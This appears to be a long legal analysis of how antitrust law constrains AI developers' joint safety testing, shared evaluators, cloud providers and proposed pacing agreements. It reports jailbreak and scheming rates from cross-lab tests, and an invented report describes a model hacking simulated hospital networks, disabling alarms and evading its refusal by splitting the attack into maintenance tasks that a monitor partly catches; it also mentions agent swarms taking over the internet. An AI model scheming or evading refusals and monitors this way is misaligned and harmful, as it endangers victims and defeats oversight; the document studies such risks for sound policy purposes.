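- **Jailbreaks:** They resisted these less well than o3 and o4-mini.
- **Hallucination:** They refused far more questions than OpenAI's models, which answered more often but made more false statements.
- **Scheming:** o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest overall rates of scheming, which broadly means deceiving people in pursuit of a hidden goal.

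Both companies warned against exact comparisons. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, and the software handled other models' use of tools poorly. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of transcripts, and Anthropic attributed these errors almost entirely to its own software.

The exercise carried little antitrust risk. It involved products already on sale, and most of the access was available to any paying customer. The relaxed filters were an exception, because they let each company see how the other's models behaved with weaker safeguards. The companies also shared results privately before publishing, to avoid misunderstandings. But both reports came out on 27 August 2025, so customers and smaller developers could read the findings too.

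### Why the companies tested only released models

Anthropic says it chose a representative sample of the most widely used models on OpenAI's API in June 2025, and that GPT-5 was not yet available. It left out o3-pro, which was already public, because the model did not work with its testing software. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that OpenAI also said it had not yet released GPT-5. Neither company mentions antitrust law in its explanation.

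These statements do not fully explain the choice. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, only weeks after Anthropic's tests, so it could probably have offered early access. Felstead's suggestion that the companies feared regulators is his own inference, which he qualifies with "potentially". ICLE's 2026 comments to the DOJ and the FTC make the same suggestion but rely on Felstead's article, so they add no independent evidence.

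Ordinary rivalry could explain the choice just as well. TechCrunch reported that Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude shortly after the tests. Anthropic said OpenAI had broken its terms of service, which forbid customers from using Claude to improve competing products. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the cutoff was unrelated to the joint tests. Still, companies that guard their public models this closely have a commercial reason not to show each other unreleased ones. Legal caution may have added to that reluctance, but the companies' accounts of the tests do not show that it did.

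Anthropic expects closely coordinated tests to remain a small part of its safety work because they take a lot of organising. It considers publishing test materials more scalable and has been releasing some of its own. Publication also reduces antitrust risk, though it will not work for tests that would teach attackers what to do.

### Rewriting a report on an unreleased model

Suppose that A finds a dangerous ability in a model it has not released. An engineer at A writes this invented report for her colleagues:

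> Heron-3, now in its last month of training on 80,000 chips, broke into 7 of 20 simulated hospital networks on 4 May without human help. Heron-2 broke into none. Heron-3 found a password in an old backup, used it to reach the login server and then switched off the alarms. It refused when we asked for the attack outright but complied when we split the job into routine maintenance tasks. Our new monitor reads all the tasks together and catches 19 in 20 attempts, but it adds 4% to the cost of each query. The monitor will be ready by 10 June, so we can still launch on 24 June. We should warn the hospital chain that has ordered early access.

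If she forwarded this to B and C, they would learn A's launch date, the approximate size of its model, one of its costs and the type of customer it has won. A lawyer and a security engineer could edit it together and send this version through the evaluator:

> A frontier model broke into simulated hospital networks without human help. It found a password in an old backup, used it to reach the login server, and switched off the alarms. It refused when testers asked for the attack outright but complied when they split the job into routine maintenance tasks. A monitor that read all the tasks together caught most attempts. The attached test will show whether another model can do the same.

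The editors kept the route of the attack and the method used to get around the refusal, because B and C need both to check their own models. They kept the idea behind the monitor but removed its cost and exact success rate. They also removed the score of 7 out of 20, because B could run the attached test on its own model and see how far ahead A was.

B can still infer things that the edited version doesn't state. B knows the model is not its own, so if only A, B and C contribute reports, it must belong to A or C. If no public model can carry out such an attack, B will also guess that this one is unreleased. A can reduce this risk further by having the evaluator send the test immediately and hold the result until A releases the model. B and C can still test their own models for the same danger, but they may not treat an unexplained test as urgent. The evaluator could ask them to run it within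 a week without saying why.

Follow-up questions can undo this editing. If an engineer at C calls to ask when the model will be released, A's engineer should decline to answer and tell her lawyer about the call.

A might have to reveal more in an emergency. If thieves copied Heron-3, B and C would need to know what it could do so they could defend their own systems against it. They still would not need to know when A planned to launch it or what the monitor cost.

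## Evaluators, auditors and cloud providers who serve several developers

In the running case, A sends its edited report to B and C through an evaluator that works with all three developers. An intermediary can lower the legal risk by removing details that competitors should not see. But it can also pass promises between developers, and a court may then find that the developers had an agreement even if they never spoke directly.

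### Why one contract with an evaluator is usually safe

A contract between a developer and its evaluator is a vertical agreement, meaning one between firms at different stages of a supply chain, such as a toy maker and a toy shop. Courts are much more suspicious of horizontal agreements, which are between competitors. US courts judge almost all vertical agreements under the rule of reason. Since *Leegin v. PSKS* (2007), that has included agreements in which a manufacturer sets a shop's minimum prices.

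The two sides of a vertical agreement usually want each other to do good work. An evaluator has no model to sell, so it gains nothing if the developer's product gets worse. Holland & Knight points out that a developer can bring evaluators inside the company without coordinating with any competitor, much as large banks host government supervisors. A contract to rent chips is also an ordinary vertical agreement, unless the cloud provider sells models too.

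Exclusive contracts need more care. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. Suppose A hired the three best evaluators and barred them from working for anyone else for five years. C might then be unable to get a credible test. If C sued, the court would look at how much of the available expertise A's contracts covered and for how long.

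Because evaluators are scarce, competitors often use the same ones. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models, published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report on 20 October 2026. Two days later it published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, as METR's *Updates* show.

### How separate contracts become one conspiracy

In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, competitors collude through a shared supplier, customer or service firm. That firm is the hub, and its agreement with each competitor is a spoke. A plaintiff must also prove a rim, which is an understanding among the competitors that each will take part because the others will. Without a rim, a court judges each spoke separately, as a vertical agreement.

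In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court found a rim, meaning an agreement among the competitors themselves, in this case eight film distributors. The manager of two linked cinema chains in Texas had sent them a letter addressed to all eight by name. He asked them not to supply their best films for later showings at cinemas that charged less than 25 cents or ran double bills. The distributors largely complied. The government had no evidence that they had discussed the letter with one another, but each knew that its competitors had received it. The demand also broke sharply with past practice, and a distributor that imposed the terms alone risked losing business to the rest.

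The hub was more active in *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000). Toys "R" Us, then the largest toy retailer in the United States, wanted to stop warehouse clubs such as Costco from undercutting it. It asked at least ten toy makers to sell the clubs only special packages, whose prices shoppers could not easily compare. The makers were reluctant to give up a growing outlet, and some agreed only on condition that their competitors did the same. Toys "R" Us relayed assurances between them and, later, complaints about makers that did not comply. In 1989, over 90% of the Mattel toys that the clubs bought were regular items, but by 1993 none were. The appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that Toys "R" Us had organised a boycott among the makers.

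Apple played a similar role in *United States v. Apple* (2015). Amazon was selling many new e-books for $9.99, which publishers thought was too low. As Apple prepared to open an e-book store in 2010, it offered the largest publishers contracts that let them set the retail price, up to caps that were mostly $12.99 or $14.99. If another store sold a book for less, the publisher had to match that price in Apple's store. This gave each publisher a reason to make Amazon accept the same system, but none wanted to confront Amazon alone. Apple kept the publishers informed of how many others had signed, and five of the six largest signed.

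The appeals court held that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy and applied the per se rule to Apple as well as to the publishers. The dissenting judge argued that Apple deserved credit for challenging Amazon, which then had about 90% of the market. Apple paid $450 million to settle related claims. An evaluator that organised an agreement among developers could be a defendant too, even though it sells no models.

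Competitors do not form an agreement, the "rim" of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, just by receiving the same advice. If an evaluator tells A, B and C to fix the same flaw, each has its own reason to fix it. The evaluator comes closer to creating a rim if it tells A what B has promised to do, especially if A would lose customers by doing it alone. The hotel guests in Atlantic City had to show a similar link between the hotels that shared pricing software.

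### Employee-like access in practice

By late November 2026, Anthropic had largely kept its September promise of employee-like access for one evaluator. OpenAI had made the same promise but had given four evaluators narrower access.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on AI alignment.

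Other evaluators get less access from Anthropic, which is setting up three levels. At the lowest level, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report on those terms. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute in public. METR is at the top level and has similar publication rights.

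OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with the AI research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and saved versions of models still in training. However, the terms fall well short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised. The agreements are short pilots. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The evaluators have no access to Slack, the company's internal messaging system. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' team and can choose which of its staff they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look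 independent at all* (2026).

An evaluator with employee-like access will probably learn when a developer's next model is due, even if it is studying something else. The developer can share this information without much antitrust risk because the evaluator is not a competitor. The main risk is that the evaluator will pass it on to competing developers. Antitrust law therefore gives a developer little reason to withhold information from an evaluator that can keep each client's secrets from the others.

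### Six safeguards and how they fail

The most basic safeguard is to assign separate staff to each client. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that METR gives every unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers evaluating the model see its output. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that developers have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But separation is hard in a small organisation, where one director may supervise every project. People also carry knowledge from one job to the next. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on some confidential evidence that METR had received through other collaborations. That is a sensible way to review Anthropic's own report, but using one developer's secrets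 to review a competitor would be a leak.

A clean team is a walled-off group that sees sensitive data and passes on only filtered results. Companies planning a merger often use one so that outside consultants can compare both sides' prices and tell managers only how much the merger would save. An evaluator's clean team could read the full threat reports from developers A, B and C and send each one only what it needs to fix its own model. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) lists a technical report by Trask and others on "double blind" evaluations, which aim to protect both the developer's and the evaluator's confidential information.

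Even a filtered answer can disclose a secret. If the clean team tells B that only B's model failed a test, B learns that A's and C's models passed. The wall also fails when a team member joins one of the developers. California voids most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor, so a promise to wait a year before joining a developer may be unenforceable there. The developers should not respond by agreeing among themselves not to hire the evaluator's staff, because the DOJ has prosecuted such agreements as crimes. The evaluator can still hold a former employee to her duty of confidentiality.

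Aggregating results from only three developers hides little, and a description in words can reveal as much as figures. If the evaluator announces that two of developers A, B and C have a model that can break into a bank, and A's model cannot, A learns that B's and C's both can. METR warns its staff that even confirming they lack access to something can reveal information by exclusion.

Publication rules can put competitors, customers and smaller firms on an equal footing by giving them all the findings at the same time. But if the evaluator sends all three developers a draft comparing their models for comment, they see each other's results before anyone else. The evaluator should send each developer only the passages about its own model. Publication rules also don't prevent people from sharing information privately by telephone.

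Publication terms also limit what the public can learn from an evaluation. Reuters describes a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. A developer can reduce antitrust risk by using this power to remove its launch date, but it can also remove an embarrassing test result, which has no such benefit. Better terms list the categories of information that a developer may redact and let the evaluator say publicly when it disagrees. thezvi reports that Apollo's agreement with OpenAI partly follows this approach. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

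Conflict-of-interest rules are meant to stop an evaluator from favouring one client, for example when it designs a test that all its clients will take. METR's *Featured Research* says that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. But Anthropic will directly pay its other announced embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

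An evaluator that refuses developers' money still has a conflict of interest, because it may lose access to a developer's models if it offends that developer. MINT Lab reports that Miles Brundage, whose organisation AVERI audits AI developers, has suggested paying auditors from a pooled industry fund or letting companies "pay but not select". A pool makes an evaluator less dependent on any one company. But if the developers jointly chose which evaluators the fund could pay, an excluded evaluator could complain of a boycott, so independent trustees should make that choice.

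Logs show who opened which file and when, and METR also keeps a record of slips and near misses. A log can help a developer prove that its pricing staff never saw a competitor's report, but it does not capture conversations between researchers, and it is useful only if someone reads it. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

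The software an evaluator uses can carry information across all these barriers. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones. If an evaluator used one developer's AI service to read another's confidential files, it could send those files to a competitor's servers. The evaluator's contracts should specify which models it may use on which client's data.

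### When a shared test shuts out a competitor

A common safety test can help competition. A small developer with a good score may win customers who would otherwise trust only well-known developers. Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, argues that shared testing methods, red-teaming rules and categories for reporting incidents reduce uncertainty for buyers and suppliers. He would protect such work unless companies use it to exclude competitors without a sound reason (Abbott, 2026, *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*). If buyers or suppliers refuse to deal with anyone who fails the test, whoever controls it can keep competitors out of the market.

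*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) concerned a heater that could not get a seal of approval from the American Gas Association. The association's members included gas companies and makers of competing heaters. According to the complaint, its tests were not objective, and the gas companies would not supply gas for a heater without the seal. The Supreme Court held that these allegations, if true, described an illegal boycott. The refusal to supply gas was crucial because it kept customers from using the heater, and so from buying it.

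In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a company misused a standards body's authority against a competitor. Hydrolevel made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive at the leading maker of such devices was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the society's boiler code. He helped draft a question about devices like Hydrolevel's, and the chairman's answer, given in the society's name, made them look unsafe. The leading maker's sales staff then used the answer against Hydrolevel. The Supreme Court held the society liable, although its leaders had not approved the scheme and the society had gained nothing from it.

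In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a private association was deciding whether its electrical code should allow plastic pipes for wiring, which would compete with steel ones. Steel companies and their allies spent more than $100,000 recruiting 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the plastic pipe lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies claimed the legal protection for petitioning government, because many governments routinely adopted the code as law. The Supreme Court rejected this claim because the association was a private body whose members had an economic interest in the result.

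An AI test could raise all three problems. Anthropic's 2025 testing software had a fault that put other companies' models at a disadvantage. It did little harm in a pilot where the fault was disclosed, but if hospitals had bought only models that passed the same test, OpenAI could have lost sales because of a defect in a competitor's software.

An evaluator that runs a shared test should therefore publish its criteria, have its own staff do the scoring and give reasons for a failure. A developer that fails should be able to appeal to someone who does not work for a competitor. The developers' engineers can help write the questions, but none of them should be able to issue an interpretation in the evaluator's name. Congress has given standards bodies some protection from damages, but that protection doesn't cover every participant.

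### The restricted membership of Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a consortium for finding security flaws, raises the question of who may join. According to aicentral, members got exclusive access to Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic described as far more capable than any public system. An April 2026 article in ProMarket argued that the arrangement could violate Section 1 and that AI companies had a record of overstating security risks to justify restricting access to their models.

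If Anthropic alone decides who may use its model, the restriction is probably lawful under Section 1. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court recognised that a seller can generally choose its customers, provided it decides independently. A security company that Anthropic left out would have lost access to a valuable tool, as can happen to any customer whom a single supplier turns away. Section 2 could still apply if Anthropic were using the restriction to gain or keep a monopoly.

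The legal position would change if the members had a say in keeping out their competitors. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), a news agency owned by its member newspapers made it harder and more expensive for a paper to join if it competed with an existing member. The Supreme Court held the rules illegal. Suppose three security companies in Glasswing jointly told Anthropic that they would leave if it admitted a fourth. Their agreement would resemble the one among the toy makers. The published criticism of Glasswing shows that outsiders are at a disadvantage, but not that members agreed to exclude them.

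Anthropic also has a serious reason to limit access, because attackers could use the model to find flaws just as defenders do. That reason would justify turning away a company that could not keep the model secure, but not rejecting a competent company merely because it competed with a member. Anthropic could protect itself by writing down its security requirements and applying them to every applicant without asking members whom they want to admit.

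### What cloud providers learn about their customers

A cloud provider can learn a great deal about a developer, and some providers could use that information in their own AI businesses. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all rent out computing capacity and sell their own AI models.

In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025), FTC staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that these partnerships could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others could not get. They also warned that the partnerships could make it costly for developers to change providers and affect other companies' access to chips and skilled staff. The staff presented these as possible effects and did not conclude that any of the companies had broken the law.

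A cloud provider's ordinary account records can reveal a developer's plans even without a partnership. Suppose developer A rents 20,000 chips in January, 60,000 in March and 20,000 again in June. The provider's model team could guess that A had finished a large training run and would probably launch a new model later in the year. The team could then bring forward its own launch.

Section 1 does little to protect A, because the provider can use the records without an agreement with another competitor. A has to rely mainly on its contract, which should bar the provider's model developers from seeing account records, limit cloud staff to the records they need for billing, maintenance and security, and let an outside auditor check compliance. If the provider instead passed A's records to B, it could become the hub of an arrangement between the two customers.

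### Refusing a customer alone or together

If a cloud provider finds that a customer is using its chips to run a stolen model or an AI agent that attacks other companies, it can normally close the account under its own terms of service. AI developers make similar decisions about their models, as Anthropic did when it cut off an OpenAI team's access to Claude.

The same refusal becomes much riskier when several providers agree on it. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers jointly refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs, saying they were protecting themselves from theft. The Supreme Court held the boycott illegal, and said it would have been illegal even if copying the dresses had been against the law. Cloud providers that jointly cut off a suspected model thief would face the same objection. They can report a theft or sue over it, but they can't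 decide guilt and punishment together.

Courts do not automatically condemn every joint refusal to deal. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a buying group that had expelled a shop. It reserved the per se rule mainly for groups that have market power or control something their competitors need. A few large cloud providers could fit that description, since a frontier developer cannot train a model without many chips. Their legal risk would be greater if they also sold models, because they would be refusing chips to a competitor.

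Competitors run less antitrust risk if they share a warning about a customer but decide separately how to respond. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), builders ordered cement for one job from several makers at a fixed price, then took all of it if the market price rose. The makers exchanged details of these orders and the names of customers who were slow to pay. The Supreme Court allowed the exchange because it helped the makers prevent fraud and each maker still decided for itself how to treat a customer.

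The table applies these cases to cloud providers.

| What happens | Likely treatment under Section 1 |
|---|---|
| One provider closes an account for its own reasons | Section 1 does not apply |
| One provider reports the customer to a public authority | Section 1 does not apply |
| One provider warns the others, and each decides separately | Rule of reason; *Cement Manufacturers* helps the providers |
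| Several providers agree to close the customer's accounts | A group boycott, with a serious risk of liability |
| Several providers agree to rent chips only to developers that pass a named test | A group boycott that closely resembles *Radiant Burners* |

The providers in the last row would be like the gas companies, and a developer without chips would be as badly off as a heater maker whose customers could not get gas. The providers could argue that the test prevents real danger, but they would be safer asking the government to require it. If it did, each provider would be obeying the law and would not need to agree with the others.

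### The evaluator and the cloud provider in the running case

A, B and C have already agreed to exchange information, and their lawyer is concerned that the evaluator might help them agree on something else.

Suppose it finds that criminals are misusing all three developers' models and recommends that they check customers' identities. In this invented example, B has a million customers who each bring in $500 a year. If B alone adds the check, 60,000 of them will leave for A or C, and B will lose $30 million a year. If all three add it, only 10,000 will leave, and B will lose $5 million a year. A promise from A and C to add the check is therefore worth $25 million a year to B.

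The evaluator can safely tell each developer how criminals misused its model and how well an identity check would work. But if it tells developer B that A and C will add the check as soon as B agrees, and then relays B's answer to them, it has helped the three competitors form an agreement, the "rim" of a hub-and-spoke arrangement. That goes beyond exchanging information, though the agreement might survive the rule of reason because the check would protect the public. The evaluator's contracts should forbid it to pass on what any developer intends to do.

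An evaluator should assign different staff to each developer and have a clean team edit the reports. If it has too few people for that, the developers should remove sensitive details from anything they send it.

The cloud provider competes with all three developers, so it should not see their unpublished test results. It should get only the threat reports that help it protect its own machines, and these should go to its cloud security staff, not to the people who build or sell its models. Its 25% stake in B could also give it access to A's and C's reports, so B should keep those reports out of papers it sends to shareholders or to directors the provider chose. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, which generally bars the same person from serving as a director or officer of two large competitors, may also prevent the provider's executives from sitting on B's board.

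Suppose the provider sees an AI agent from A's account attacking other customers. It can shut down the machines involved, tell A, report the attack to the authorities and warn the group about the method used. But it should not ask B whether to cut A off altogether. The provider and B both compete with A, so a court could treat a joint decision to refuse A chips as a boycott.

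## When cooperation turns into a limit on release or development

Developers can warn one another about a danger without promising to do anything about it. Their legal risk rises sharply once they agree on a response, because the response may limit what customers can buy.

Suppose two bakeries buy flour from the same mill, and one finds glass in a sack. If it warns the other, each can check its own flour and decide whether to open the next day. If they instead agree to close for a week, customers can't buy from either, even if one has clean flour.

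To apply this distinction to AI, a lawyer can ask what each developer could still do after the conversation without breaking a promise to the other. If developer A only warns developer B about a problem, B can still fix its model, delay it or launch it immediately, but if B has promised A that it will wait, launching would break that promise.

### From shared tests to a general slowdown

The table orders five kinds of agreement from the least restrictive to the most.

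| What the developers agree on | What each one gives up | Likely treatment under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods | Nothing, if each decides when to run a test and how to respond | Rule of reason, low risk |
| Common risk thresholds | Nothing if they are advice; the right to release a failing model if they bind | Rule of reason, with more risk if they bind |
| Notice before each release | Secrecy about launch dates | Rule of reason, but strong evidence if launches later fall into line |
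| Delay after a specific finding | The right to launch for a limited time | Unsettled, with a serious risk of the per se rule |
| A general pacing agreement | The right to choose how fast to develop | Probably the per se rule |

A shared threshold defines the test result at which a model counts as too dangerous. In Holland & Knight's example, a model that could exploit software flaws on its own at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety checks before its developer trained it further or released it.

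The Supreme Court recognised in *Allied Tube*, the case about plastic pipes, that a product standard is "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products". The Court accepted that standards can benefit buyers if the process keeps members with a commercial interest from biasing the result. AI thresholds are open to this bias because a developer that helps set one gains influence over when a competitor's model can launch, as aicentral points out. If developer A knows that its next model succeeds in 45% of hacking tests and developer B's in 55%, a 50% threshold would hold back only B's model.

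Thresholds are less likely to violate antitrust law when they are voluntary. In *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), a trade association had delayed certifying a new type of rod for oil pumps. An appeals court ruled for the association because the association had not stopped anyone from buying uncertified rods.

A developer that promises to notify competitors before a release has to reveal its launch date, one of the most sensitive facts it has. If B must give A and C 30 days' notice, A can cut its prices the week before B's launch. The promise also causes a short delay, because B can't sell a finished model until the notice period ends. Hospitals and security agencies may need time to prepare for a dangerous model, but B can notify them without telling A and C.

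*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a detailed scheme for the fourth kind of agreement, a delay after a specific finding. Under this scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the others, who stop work on similar models. The developers resume work once they have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

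The legal risk of such a scheme depends on how the developers commit to it. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) sees little concern if each developer decides for itself under public pressure, but warns that a formal agreement to pause could be illegal per se. A middle option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one developer's failed test would still stop another's work. If each developer signed only because the others did, a court could also treat the auditor as the hub of a hub-and-spoke arrangement.

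Felstead also notes that a pause works only if developers commit to it, notify one another, check compliance and punish anyone who cheats. But each of these features also helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

### What Amodei proposed

The best-known proposal for a general slowdown is *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive published on 12 September 2026 (Amodei, 2026). Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so progress has sped up drastically since the summer. The second is the July attack on Hugging Face, which convinced him that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He believes that an extra year or two of safety research would greatly reduce the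 risk.

By pacing, Amodei means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. He does not propose to halt training. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
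3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, this step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Only the second step requires competitors to agree with each other. A company can admit evaluators on its own, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not cover treaties between governments. Holland & Knight reports that coordination among competitors could extend to limits on computing power for training, how developers structure training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI.

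Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult. He wanted the US government to mediate the developers' talks or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", the Los Angeles Times reports. A waiver for conversations would not cover the second step, because developers allowed to discuss the pace of AI would still need protection for any promise to slow it. A footnote in the essay, which Holland & Knight quotes, refers more broadly to "waivers of antitrust restrictions" for the forms of coordination that the law makes difficult.

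Some critics call the plan a cartel. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the plan would protect large companies from newcomers, but it quotes a passage showing that Amodei considered regulation of all US frontier developers "the most effective method of pacing". Regulation may also burden newcomers, but asking the government for it is not a private agreement among competitors.

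Amodei moved further in that direction in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation that would include a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and describes steps that Anthropic is taking alone. Both approaches carry much less antitrust risk than the second step of his September plan.

### Why OpenAI said it needed no waiver

OpenAI took a different position on the waiver a few days after the September essay. Chris Lehane said the company did not need one for the safety talks it had already begun with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable, which relayed a Bloomberg report. The talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety and not to include a broader agreement to slow or halt development.

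Lehane and Amodei could both be right, because they were describing different activities. Developers probably don't need a waiver to compare test methods, but they almost certainly need one to agree to limit their progress. Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, supports the first point, writing that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. But Lehane's statement holds only if he described the talks accurately. If someone proposed a common release date at one of them, calling the meetings "safety talks" would not protect the companies.

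The subscribers' class action already quotes both chief executives' remarks about a waiver as evidence, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

### The case against agreements to slow down

Competition law protects customers' access to more and better products, and an agreement among developers to slow development or release could reduce both the number and the quality of products. If a court treated a pause as a limit on output and applied the per se rule, the developers could not defend it on safety grounds.

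Competitors can harm customers without selling less, by agreeing not to improve their products. In 1969 the DOJ sued the main American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to hold back equipment that reduced exhaust pollution, including by installing it only on a common date. The companies settled without admitting the claims. The European Commission has since fined carmakers over a similar agreement. An agreement to release weaker AI models for a year would raise the same objection, even if developers sold as many subscriptions as before and could argue that their output had not fallen.

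Agreements among developers can also deprive customers of safety improvements. Roger Alford, a Notre Dame law professor and former second in command at the DOJ's Antitrust Division, warned that an agreement not to deploy safety measures could expose developers to a claim of this kind, according to the French technology site Clubic. For example, A, B and C might agree that none of them will add a costly misuse monitor before the others do. They would save money, and their customers would go without the monitor.

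The most important precedent against a safety defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen one of them. A client who disliked the fee could then go to another engineer, but could not compare fees at the start. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do cheap, dangerous work on buildings and bridges.

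The Supreme Court refused to consider whether the society was right about the danger. It held that the rule of reason "does not support a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". Congress had decided in the Sherman Act that competition generally serves the public, and a court could not revisit that decision for one industry. The Court added that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to a repeal of the Act.

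The argument that AI developers must slow down because racing is too dangerous closely resembles the engineers' argument in *Professional Engineers*. The developers could respond that a runaway AI system might harm everyone, while a collapsing bridge harms one town. Felstead thinks this may have merit because the harm would be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But he doubts that a court would agree, and *Professional Engineers* contains no exception for especially large dangers.

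The decision does not prohibit every safety rule. The Court said that ethical standards may regulate and promote competition, but it objected to the engineers' rule because that rule suppressed competition on price. The ban also applied to every project, however simple. An agreement that no developer will sell a model with a particular flaw before fixing it would be narrower than the engineers' rule. It would also be easier to connect to product quality than an agreement to build more slowly.

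John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, made a similar point about wording. According to Clubic, he thinks the developers put themselves in a difficult position by publicly calling for a slowdown, and that they could have emphasized joint work on safety protocols, with later releases merely as a consequence. That wording helps only if it describes what the companies actually do. If their emails showed that the protocols were a means of delaying everyone's models, a court would disregard the label.

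### The case for some agreements

A limit on competition can be lawful if it supports something else the parties legitimately do together. Lawyers call such a limit an ancillary restraint. The future President Taft, then an appeals court judge, gave the classic account in *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel* (1898). Suppose a baker sells her shop and promises not to open another on the same street for two years. Without that promise, the buyer would pay much less, because her customers might follow her to a new shop. The promise can be lawful because it is part of a real sale and goes no further than the sale requires.

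*Aya Healthcare v. AMN Healthcare* (2021) shows how courts apply the doctrine today. AMN supplied travelling nurses to hospitals and used a competitor, Aya, to fill some of the posts. Aya had promised not to recruit AMN's staff. The federal appeals court that covers California judged the promise under the rule of reason because it was subordinate to the companies' joint work and reasonably necessary for it. Without the promise, AMN could hardly have given Aya access to its business, because Aya might have taken its employees.

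David Lawrence, a former policy director of the DOJ's Antitrust Division, has argued that the doctrine protects agreements to prevent catastrophic risk. Clubic reports his view and adds the condition that the restraint must not be the agreement's main purpose.

This condition separates a short delay from a general slowdown. If A, B and C jointly build a fix for a flaw that all their models share, they might need to wait for it before releasing those models. The repair is a project separate from the delay, which ends when the repair is done. In a general pacing agreement, slowing down is itself the purpose. The developers could name safety research as the main project, but they already do such research without agreeing to limit their pace. They would have to show that the research cannot succeed unless everyone slows down, which is close to arguing that competition is unsafe.

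Another argument starts from market failure, where competition does not give people what they would collectively choose. In a passage Felstead quotes, Amanda Askell and others call careless racing a collective action problem. Every developer might be better off if all were careful, but each fears losing ground if it is careful alone. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused.

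According to Clubic, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, replied to Amodei's essay that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models, because customers will not buy a dangerous product. This argument is more convincing for harm to customers than for harm to other people. A company whose AI assistant deletes its files will probably look for another assistant. But a criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital has no reason to stop buying it, and the patients cannot pressure the developer by refusing to buy a model they were not paying for.

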